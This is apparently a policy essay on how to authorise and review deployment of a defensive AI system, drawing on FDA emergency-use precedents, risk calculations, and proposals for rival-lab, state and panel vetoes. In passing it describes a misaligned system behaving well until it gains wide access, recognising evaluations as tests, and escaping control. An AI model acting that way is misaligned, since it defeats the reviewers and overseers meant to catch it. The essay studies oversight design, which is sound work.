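The United States and China have made more progress with each other, but on narrower matters. In September they agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

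Later that month Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Washington moved the same week to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips.

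An incident channel might lower q, the chance that a defensive deployment provokes a war, because Washington could use it to warn Beijing beforehand and explain what the system would do. Shared testing methods could help more in the long run. If Chinese experts knew how the Americans had tested a system, they could judge the results for themselves, without either government having to accept the other's certificate.

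## How can the decision be made in time?

The US government could warn the Chinese government about a deployment in an afternoon, but giving it or anyone else a part in the decision would take much longer, because each new participant would first have to study the system. Whoever decides how much time is left therefore largely decides who takes part. An international panel could take part if there were a year, and a national agency perhaps could if there were a month. Only the developer could if there were a day, as when Anthropic gave itself 24 hours to decide whether its staff could use Mythos Preview widely.

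The party that wants to deploy often controls how much time is left for review. The developer knows before anyone else that its system is nearly ready, and it chooses when to tell people. A company with a six-month lead could spend five months testing in private and then truthfully report that an outside review would use up the rest of its lead. It may also supply the only estimate of how close its rivals are. Anthropic's 2023 policy included an emergency exception under which the company itself would have judged whether a rogue actor was about to cause a catastrophe. A company's claim that catastrophe is imminent might well be true, and in that case a fair but slow process could let it happen.

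### What a month of review is worth

A review can lower the system's own risk, because the developer repairs the faults that reviewers find, but it can also raise the risk from rivals, who keep working in the meantime. If the system's own risk is 3% today and rivals' risk after deployment is 6%, deploying now gives a total risk of 1 − 0.97 × 0.94, or about 8.8%. In this example, a month's review would cut the system's own risk to 2%.

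| Choice | System's own risk | Rivals' risk after deployment | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 3% | 6% | 8.8% |
| Review for a month while rivals advance slowly | 2% | 6.3% | 8.2% |
| Review for a month while rivals advance quickly | 2% | 7.5% | 9.4% |

The review is equally good in both cases, but it does more good than harm only if rivals' risk stays below about 7.0%. The developer gains from a short review, so its length should depend on evidence about rivals from someone other than the developer, such as an intelligence service or an institute that has tested their models.

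Even with slow rivals, a review should end at some point. If a second month cut the system's own risk only from 2% to 1.7%, while rivals' risk rose again from 6.3% to 6.6%, the total would stay at about 8.2%. Reviewers can nearly always think of another useful test, so they also need a reason to stop.

### Emergency authorisation of medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally approves a medicine only after its maker has shown that it is safe and effective, which usually takes years of trials. Since 2004, American law has also allowed emergency use authorisations, which let people use an unapproved product sooner.

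FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) sets four conditions for emergency authorization. The disease must be serious or life-threatening. It must be reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective", a standard that requires less evidence than ordinary approval. The product's known and potential benefits must outweigh its known and potential risks, and there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative.

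A certifier of defensive AI could usefully borrow the last condition. The developer would have to show that no safer option, whether a weaker system, a deal with its rivals or a government order to stop them, would reduce the danger enough. The lower standard of evidence is a worse model, because the break-even already rises when rivals become more dangerous. A certifier who also asked for less proof because of that danger would count it twice. If there is no time for a test, the certifier should use the higher estimate of p that applies without it.

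Before the FDA can authorise a particular medicine for emergency use, the Secretary of Health and Human Services must declare that circumstances justify such use, based on a finding by the Secretary's own department, Homeland Security or Defense. The medicine's maker can't make that declaration. But the FDA is part of the Secretary's department, so the declaration and the authorisation aren't fully independent.

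### One drug in a day, one vaccine in three weeks

The Secretary made the declaration for COVID-19 drugs on 27 March 2020, according to the FDA. The next day, an office in the same department that develops medicines for emergencies asked the FDA to authorise the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, and the FDA agreed that day. One department had therefore declared the emergency, requested the authorisation and granted it. The Nation (Thailand)'s *FDA revokes emergency authorization for antimalarial drugs touted by Trump* (2020) reports that President Trump had repeatedly promoted both drugs and that critics accused the FDA of putting politics ahead of science.

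The evidence of benefit was thin. A memorandum from the FDA (2020) lists laboratory tests, a brief report on 100 patients in China and a non-randomised French study of 20 patients. The decision was less reckless than this evidence suggests, because doctors knew the drugs' side effects from long use and were already giving them to COVID-19 patients. The FDA also limited the authorisation to hospital patients who couldn't join a clinical trial, partly because hospitals could watch them closely.

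On 15 June, after 79 days, the FDA revoked the authorisation. A randomised trial in 150 patients had found that hydroxychloroquine did not clear the virus any better than ordinary care, and a much larger trial had found no evidence that it saved lives. Doctors were also reporting serious heart problems in patients taking the drug.

Part of the mistake was already detectable in March. When FDA scientists re-examined the laboratory studies, they found that the studies had compared the dose that stopped the virus in a dish with the high concentration the drug reaches in lung tissue. The studies should have used the much lower concentration of free drug. On that comparison, the authorised doses were unlikely to stop the virus, and doses high enough to do so would have been too toxic. A few more weeks of review might have revealed this error without a new trial.

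The FDA used the same legal procedure much more convincingly for the first COVID-19 vaccine. Pfizer and BioNTech applied on 20 November 2020 (FDA official Fink, 2020, *Emergency Use Authorization Overview and Considerations for COVID-19 Vaccines*). The FDA's outside advisers voted 17–4 in favour on 10 December, and the agency authorised the vaccine the next day, three weeks after the request (Mezher, 2020, *FDA authorizes Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use*). The FDA acted under intense political pressure and little more than a week after the British regulator, according to BioWorld's *Pfizer, Biontech win FDA's first COVID-19 vaccine authorization*.

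The three-week review followed months of preparation. The companies had run a large randomised trial, and the FDA had told vaccine developers what it would require before any of them applied. The hydroxychloroquine decision had neither advantage. Officials in March also had less time to prepare, so the comparison isn't a controlled test of the two approaches. But it does show that a review's length is a poor guide to its quality unless one also knows what the reviewers had done beforehand.

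### What each safeguard costs

*Criteria fixed in advance* make it harder to lower the standard once somebody badly wants approval. In October 2020 the FDA wanted Covid-19 vaccine makers to follow trial volunteers for a median of two months after the last injection, and to apply for authorization only after at least five severe cases among placebo recipients, New Hampshire Public Radio (2020) reported. That made a vaccine unlikely before the November presidential election. WHYY's *FDA publishes vaccine guidelines opposed by White House* quotes an administration official who saw "no clinical or medical reason" for the two months. The White House blocked the guidance, so the FDA put the criteria in an appendix to papers for a public meeting. The White House then reportedly dropped its objections, according to BioPharma Dive.

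This took time, and cases, hospitalisations and deaths all rose between the advisers' October and December meetings, as Fink noted. The FDA's Krause and Gruber (2020), in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, argued that public confidence would depend on how rigorous the criteria were, including the length of follow-up. If they were right, a faster authorisation might have led fewer people to take the vaccine.

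For a defensive AI system, a government could publish the highest acceptable risk and the kind of evidence about rivals that would justify a shorter review. It could keep the test questions secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. But AI changes so quickly that criteria written a year earlier may not cover the current dangers, and changing them in a crisis would defeat their purpose.

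*Standing reviewers with continuous access* can finish most of the review before anyone declares an emergency. The FDA says it can authorise a product within hours or days if it has already reviewed enough information. Reviewers of an AI system could similarly follow it through training and then check only what had changed at the end. CAISI's agreements with developers already allow testing before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Continuous access costs money and gives more people a chance to leak or steal a model. Reviewers who work beside the same engineers for years may also come to share their optimism.

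*Legislative pre-authorisation* lets elected representatives debate the limits before an emergency. A law could name the official who declares an emergency, the defensive acts it permits and the maximum risk allowed. Under American medicines law, officials can act on a "significant potential" for an emergency. They did so in August 2025 over the New World screwworm, a parasitic fly, according to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization*. The FDA can then authorise a product in advance, and people can use it in the emergency without further approval unless important new information appears. This would be harder with AI, because new models come out every few months and each brings new information.

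The legislature also can't foresee how later officials will interpret its laws. In September 2001, Congress authorised force against those responsible for that month's terrorist attacks and anyone who harboured them. More than a decade later, presidents were citing the same law to justify fighting Islamic State. Officials could similarly stretch a vague permission to use AI against "dangerous foreign projects".

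*Narrow and staged permission* lets some of the defence begin while the review continues. In the hospital example, the system might first suggest repairs for staff to install, then install them itself in one hospital, and only later work across the country. This could help most when rivals are moving quickly. Suppose limited use during the month kept the risk from rivals to 6.5% instead of 7.5%, but raised the system's own risk from 2% to 2.1%. The combined risk would be about 8.5%, lower than if the system were fully deployed at once or held back until the review ended.

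Staged deployment is good at catching obvious faults, but it doesn't solve the King Lear problem, because a misaligned system could behave well until it has wide access. The early stages also protect fewer people and may still alert rivals.

With *automatic expiry*, anyone who wants to keep using the system has to make the case for renewal. The FDA's emergency authorisations normally last until the declaration behind them ends, but that declaration has no fixed end date. The COVID-19 declaration outlasted the public health emergency, which the United States ended in May 2023. A certificate with a fixed expiry date, perhaps 30 days away, would be stricter. But if hospitals came to depend on the system, officials would be reluctant to let the certificate lapse, and renewal could become a formality. Expiry also has no effect on a system that has already escaped.

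*Compulsory review afterwards* adds almost no delay and can catch mistakes missed in a hurry. The FDA must review its emergency authorisations periodically and publish its reasons for granting or ending them. If an authorisation lasts more than a year, the agency must tell the maker in writing what stands in the way of full approval. These duties are useful only if somebody keeps collecting evidence. The FDA could correct its mistake over hydroxychloroquine because researchers were still running randomised trials.

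The reviewers should also be protected from retaliation by people they might embarrass. Rick Bright, who had led the office that requested hydroxychloroquine, objected that some imported doses came from factories the FDA hadn't inspected. The FDA said it had tested the imported drugs. By June, Bright had been transferred to another agency and was seeking his old job back, according to the Associated Press' *US revokes emergency use of malaria drugs vs. coronavirus* (2020).

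A later review of an AI deployment would have to judge more than the outcome. A system with a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe will cause none 94% of the time, so a reckless decision will usually look like a success. Reviewers should ask whether the evidence justified the decision when officials made it, and whether rivals were really as close as the developer claimed. A developer that expected a heavy penalty for exaggerating would have more reason to be honest at the start. Neither a review nor a penalty could repair a permanent loss of control. The law firm Paul, Weiss warns that action after release won't always work even for ordinary commercial models, particularly open-source ones that anybody can download and copy.

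### How long AI reviewers get

| Review | Time | Can the product go ahead without the reviewers' approval? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's review of hydroxychloroquine | Less than a day | No |
| FDA's review of the first COVID-19 vaccine | Three weeks | No |
| Anthropic's internal review of Mythos Preview before wide staff use | 24 hours | The developer reviewed its own model |
| Apollo Research's tests of GPT-6 Astra | Three days | Yes |
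| Anthropic's outside reviewers of risk reports | 30 days to comment | Yes |
| US government's voluntary framework | Up to 30 days | Unclear |
| EU AI Act | No review period before release | Yes |

The FDA reviewed the vaccine in three weeks, less than the American 30 days, but it had trial results from tens of thousands of people and knew how to measure illness. AI reviewers have no comparable way to measure p. Anthropic's first misalignment safety case took six months, so a month might be enough to reject a system but probably not to approve one for the country's hospital networks.

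The 30-day period also wasn't based on an estimate of how fast rivals were moving. It was 90 days in an earlier draft of the executive order, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). David Sacks defended the cut by saying that developers could comply with 30 days without delaying new releases. That concern is reasonable for a commercial product, but the right period for a defensive deployment might be 90 days if rivals were far behind and three days if they were about to deploy something worse.

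Reviewers may also start late. Axios reported in August that officials had encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the released version. The tests then cover the system people will use, but the reviewers lose the months of preparation that made the vaccine decision fast. The order sets no deadline for deciding whether a model needs the review, so the whole process could take longer than 30 days.

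The reported terms would limit employees' access to the model during the review and require developers to log who used it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) notes that this would address a company's own use of a model it hasn't released, which is often overlooked. The limits could also delay safety research inside the developer. A staged permission could let a small, closely watched team continue that research.

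The framework excludes open models, so a careful developer with a closed model could wait a month while a less careful one published its model for anybody to copy. If every developer subject to American law had to wait the same month, the risk from rivals would rise more slowly and the review would do less harm to safety.

According to Axios, the framework doesn't clearly define a state-of-the-art model or a national security risk, and the review would involve various officials rather than a single office. At the FDA, by contrast, the commissioner or a deputy signs each emergency authorisation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president in September to publish the framework. Secrecy may protect the tests, but it weakens criteria fixed in advance, because officials could change them during a crisis without outsiders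 noticing.

A better rule might set a default review period of one month and let officials shorten or extend it only on evidence about rivals from sources other than the developer. A missed deadline wouldn't count as approval, just as a medicine stays unauthorised until the FDA acts. But officials would share the safety regulator's bias towards refusal and would seldom shorten the review, even when rivals' risk was rising towards 7.5%. They would need to publish their reasons for waiting as well as for acting, at least once disclosing them was no longer dangerous.

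## Could the decision be divided among several bodies?

Each candidate for the job of certifier lacks something that another one has.

| Candidate | Knowledge of the system | Knowledge of rivals | Independence | Speed | Power to forbid | Answerable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The best available | Weak, with a reason to exaggerate the danger | None | Days | Its own system only | Its owners |
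| Outside auditor | Whatever the developer or the law lets it see | Almost none | Limited while developers choose and pay it | Weeks or months | None | Its client, or a licensing office |
| Safety institute | Good where developers cooperate | Some, from testing many companies' models | Fair towards developers, weak towards its own government | Weeks | None | Its government |
| National government | Weak without an institute | Probably the best, through its intelligence services | Weak, because it buys, promotes and competes | Hours to stop a system, weeks to judge one | Strong at home | Its own voters |
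| International body | None yet | Good if the leading projects admit it | Depends on its members | Slow until governments have founded and staffed it | Only through governments | Potentially everyone, through their governments |

Dividing the work would let each body do the part it does best. It could also combine their weaknesses, so the details matter.

### One judgment, four jobs

According to Buhl and colleagues, the developer normally writes the safety case, somebody else reviews it, and a decision-maker decides. Sometimes a regulator both reviews and decides. The national regulators in Belfield's plan would work similarly, drawing on tests by safety institutes and other outsiders. They could ask for more tests or better safeguards instead of refusing outright.

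These steps cover p, the system's own risk. A defensive deployment also needs an estimate of the risk from rivals and a limit on acceptable risk, which makes four jobs:

- The developer supplies the evidence about its system.
- A safety institute, or an auditor that the developer neither picks nor pays, checks the evidence and estimates p.
- A panel with access to intelligence estimates the risk from rivals with and without the deployment, and the chance of provoking a war.
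- Elected representatives decide in advance how much risk is acceptable.

In the running example, the institute would report that p is 2.2%, and the panel would supply the two figures for rivals' risk. If the legislature had decided to count a catastrophe the system causes as twice as bad as one it fails to prevent, the developer would have to hold back and couldn't change that result by exaggerating the danger from rivals. If the panel reported its figures before learning p, it couldn't easily adjust them to get the verdict it wanted either.

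The hospitals would also need a role. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) points out that a provider knows its model best but often doesn't know the local rules, the chain of approval or how much damage a particular act could do. A hospital's engineers know which computer runs the ventilators, so they should be able to refuse any single repair, whatever the other bodies have certified.

Setting the limit is probably the hardest job to assign. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), it is still unclear how developers could apply risk limits consistently enough for outsiders to compare them. But a limit doesn't depend on anyone's trade secrets, so an international body could help set one long before it could inspect a laboratory.

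Dividing the decision also makes it easier to avoid blame, because after a disaster each body could say that its own part was correct. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that building, checking and stopping AI systems are already separate responsibilities, with no structure connecting them. It recommends that a named person own every consequential decision, and that a record be made, before anyone acts, of who objected and what the answer was. Even with four bodies involved, somebody would still have to sign the authorisation and accept the risk.

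### How drug approval divides the work

Ordinary drug approval in the United States is already divided in roughly this way. The company runs the trials under the FDA's rules, a committee of outsiders may advise the agency in public, and the agency decides. According to the FDA, a committee ordinarily has nine standing members, and most committees include a consumer representative and an industry representative. The agency announces each meeting at least 15 days ahead, and the public can speak.

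Typically, the consumer representative has a vote and the industry representative doesn't, according to Friends of Cancer Research, an American advocacy group. Rival AI developers could also have a non-voting seat, so that they could point out faults in a system but not block it.

The advice isn't binding, but the FDA often follows it. In a study reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the agency followed 40 of 60 negative votes on initial approvals. Many of the approvals that went against a vote came years later, possibly after new evidence, so the agency probably overruled its advisers less often than the figures suggest. However, the FDA can usually choose not to consult a committee. Only 114 of 482 new drugs and biological products went to one before approval, according to Relias Media's *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees*. An AI law would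 have to make the hearing compulsory, because a government in a hurry would be tempted to skip it.

Some officials would rather advisory committees didn't vote. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, said that full-time civil servants should decide on approval and that committees give their best advice on other questions. George Tidmarsh, until recently the head of the agency's drug centre, reportedly called meetings on individual drugs "redundant". The newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills replies that without a vote, the agency or the company could more easily spin the discussion. Califf is right about who should decide, but a recorded vote leaves the decision with officials and makes it harder for them to ignore the advice without giving a reason.

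The comparison with drug approval fails in several ways. A drug mostly endangers patients who agreed to take it, and each country's regulator decides for its own patients, whereas a defensive AI system endangers people everywhere. AI reviewers also have nothing comparable to a drug trial yet.

The FDA's public hearings would also be harder to copy. If the FDA refuses a drug, the disease remains, and doctors know roughly how many people it kills. The harm from refusing a defensive system depends on secret foreign projects, so a committee that met in public could hear only part of the case. It could hear the rest in private and publish its vote, but outsiders would then have to trust its members more.

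Those members would also be hard to find. Hatheway writes that most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go into the private sector. Researchers who stay in universities often depend on companies for computing power.

### Two out of three, or all three?

Suppose three reviewers judge every system independently. Each misses a dangerous system 20% of the time and wrongly refuses a safe one 10% of the time.

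Suppose three bodies review a system independently, and each approves a dangerous system 20% of the time and a safe one 90% of the time. If all three must approve, they pass a dangerous system 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time, but they refuse a safe one 1 − 0.9³ = 27% of the time. If two approvals are enough, they pass a dangerous system 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of the time and refuse a safe one only 2.8% of the time.

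Requiring unanimity lets through fewer dangerous systems than majority rule, but the overall risk can be about the same because refusing a system also carries risk. Suppose that 100 of a thousand systems are dangerous and would cause a catastrophe if deployed, and that the risk of a catastrophe from rivals is 6% after a safe deployment and 10% after a refusal. Under unanimity, developers deploy about 657 systems, fewer than one of them dangerous, and hold back 343. Under majority rule, they deploy about 885, ten of them dangerous. The average risk of catastrophe is 7.4% under either rule, compared with 8.6% with a single reviewer.

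The tie is a coincidence of these numbers, and small changes break it.

| Situation | Average risk if all three must approve | Average risk if two must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewers, as above | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Rivals are twice as dangerous | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| Rivals are half as dangerous | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| Half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot | 8.3% | 7.7% |
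| One reviewer refuses everything | 10.0% | 7.4% |
| One reviewer approves everything | 7.4% | 9.7% |

A veto does more harm when inaction is more dangerous. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention rocket launches, where every station reports in turn and one "no-go" holds the rocket. That rule works well for rockets because a rocket on the pad harms nobody, but leaving a defensive system switched off exposes people to rivals' AI. Vetoes also create the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, since one body's mistaken objection can block a deployment that should go ahead.

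The shared blind spot is probably the most realistic of these complications. If all three reviewers rely on the developer's own test results, they will all miss any fault those tests didn't reveal. In the table, such faults account for half of each reviewer's misses. A dangerous system then gets past all three about 10% of the time instead of 0.8%, while the reviewers still refuse 27% of safe systems. Requiring all three to approve is then only slightly better than using one reviewer.

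Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors be able to define their own measures and criteria instead of validating the ones a company has selected. One reviewer who ran new tests might therefore add more than two who reviewed the old ones. But even separate tests would share a blind spot if the system recognised them all as tests.

### A vote for a competing company

A competitor has the skill to examine a system and a strong motive to find faults. In July 2026 Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, proposed that leading developers review one another's models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. By September he wanted to include "three or four" leading Chinese companies. He admitted the plan might not be perfect but thought it far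 more likely to find problems than having developers evaluate their own models. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reports that he said his rivals had not agreed.

Competitors are well suited to finding faults, but if they also vote, neither unanimity nor majority rule protects against both obstruction and collusion. A company gains customers when it delays a rival's launch, so it might refuse everything. Under unanimity, nobody could then deploy, and the average risk would go back to 10%. Majority rule prevents a single reviewer from blocking every system this way. But the companies would judge one another repeatedly, and each could approve a rival's system in return for leniency towards its own. If one reviewer approved everything, majority rule would let through 36% of dangerous systems, compared with 4% under unanimity.

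Developers have already tested each other's models without having a vote on their release. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic briefly opened their models to each other for joint safety tests, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. In September 2026 they were reportedly negotiating a legally binding agreement to continue, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*. Each would test the other's commercially available models and keep none of the other's data. Such tests could find faults that a developer had missed in its own model. But because they would cover only models already on the market, they would come too late for a decision about release and would exclude a defensive system that was never sold.

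### A vote for a rival state

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that could refuse any computation that breaks a shared set of rules. In the simplest version, changing the rules requires a digital signature from every "approver", probably a major state or group of states, so any approver that disagreed could block the change.

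If every state had to approve a new restriction, any of them could block it, so the state most tolerant of risk would decide. If every state had to approve a deployment instead, the most cautious or most hostile one would decide. Both arrangements require unanimity, but when states disagree, the first lets a risky activity continue and the second stops it.

The rules would also expire, perhaps every three months, so that everybody had to install the latest version. The chips would lock if the rules weren't renewed, so one state could demand concessions in return for its signature. It might also secretly free its own chips from the rules and then refuse to sign, which would disable everyone else's. Letting a majority extend the old rules would prevent this, but with only three approvers, two could join forces against the third.

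Aarne and Petrie also consider deciding by supermajority. They expect major powers to insist on a veto, because other states could otherwise combine against one country, for example to make it share its technology. One argument they give for vetoes is that AI development might endanger all of humanity and should perhaps need the consent of every major stakeholder. They think vetoes would be more practical if a dispute stopped only the chips used for research and left existing systems running. A hospital would want that exception if a defensive system was halfway through repairing its network.

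Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an American or Chinese inspector could approve a training run, reject it, or require changes before approving it. The treaty's technical body could also pause a run already under way if the model showed worrying behaviour, but either country could veto the pause.

If China had a vote on an American system, it would probably vote based on what the system could do to China. It would refuse a system able to disable Chinese laboratories, however low p was. It might approve one that only repaired American hospitals, but ask for something in return. Neither vote would be much evidence of whether the system was safe. A narrower arrangement could let China examine the evidence and publish objections, and give it a veto only over acts that reach its own territory, most of which already require its consent under international law.

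### What else people have proposed

Some developers want a joint body to check AI models. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American-led standards body to test frontier models before deployment for dangers such as deceptive behaviour and help with cyberattacks, as Webull's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google* reports. Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the proposal. By September, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had discussed creating a standards body together, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*.

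Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates American brokers under government supervision. Most brokers have to belong to it, so they can't choose a more lenient regulator. But thousands of member firms fund it, while an AI body would depend on a handful of companies for funding and could lose much of its budget if one left.

An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, includes a version in which one auditor tests several developers' models and all of them pause if any model fails. A refusal would then put the failed developer at less of a disadvantage than an ordinary veto would, because the participating rivals stop too. But false alarms would be a serious problem. If six developers each had a safe system and the auditor wrongly failed 10% of safe systems, it would halt all six 47% of the time. Developers outside the agreement, including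 secret state projects, would carry on.

Rosenbacke and colleagues go further than testing and propose an independent team inside each laboratory, with the same access as employees and the power to stop certain acts, such as releasing a model above a stated level of ability or letting AI agents work outside a sealed test environment. All participating developers would pay into a common fund, so no company would pay its own supervisor. Concerns would go to a named senior person, then to the board and finally to an outside body, with a time limit at each step. The teams could use their power to stop acts only once a set number of developers had signed, so no developer would have to accept the restriction alone.

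The paper acknowledges that a contract may not hold when it is most needed, because a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw or move the work abroad. It therefore argues that lasting oversight will need a law. The supervisors would still depend on the company for access, and many would have worked for a developer. A supervisor may also have a power and never use it. The paper gives the example of Credit Suisse, where the Swiss regulator had voiced concerns for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the subject.

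Developers' behaviour suggests that they would resist giving outsiders the power to stop a deployment. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, though both still choose the evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that both then sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic said this was not true of all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decided for themselves what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it removed only confidential information and let evaluators disclose major redactions.

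Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump are also obstacles to coordinated action. Competition law could be another, since an agreement among rivals about when each may release a product can look like a cartel.

Even if developers overcame all this, a joint body or a supervisor would judge only whether a system is dangerous. None of these plans gives anyone the job of estimating the harm a refusal would do. A supervisor whose only power is to stop things would share the safety regulator's bias towards refusal. The separate panel on rivals could correct that bias, but only if whoever signs the authorisation had to respond to its estimate in writing.
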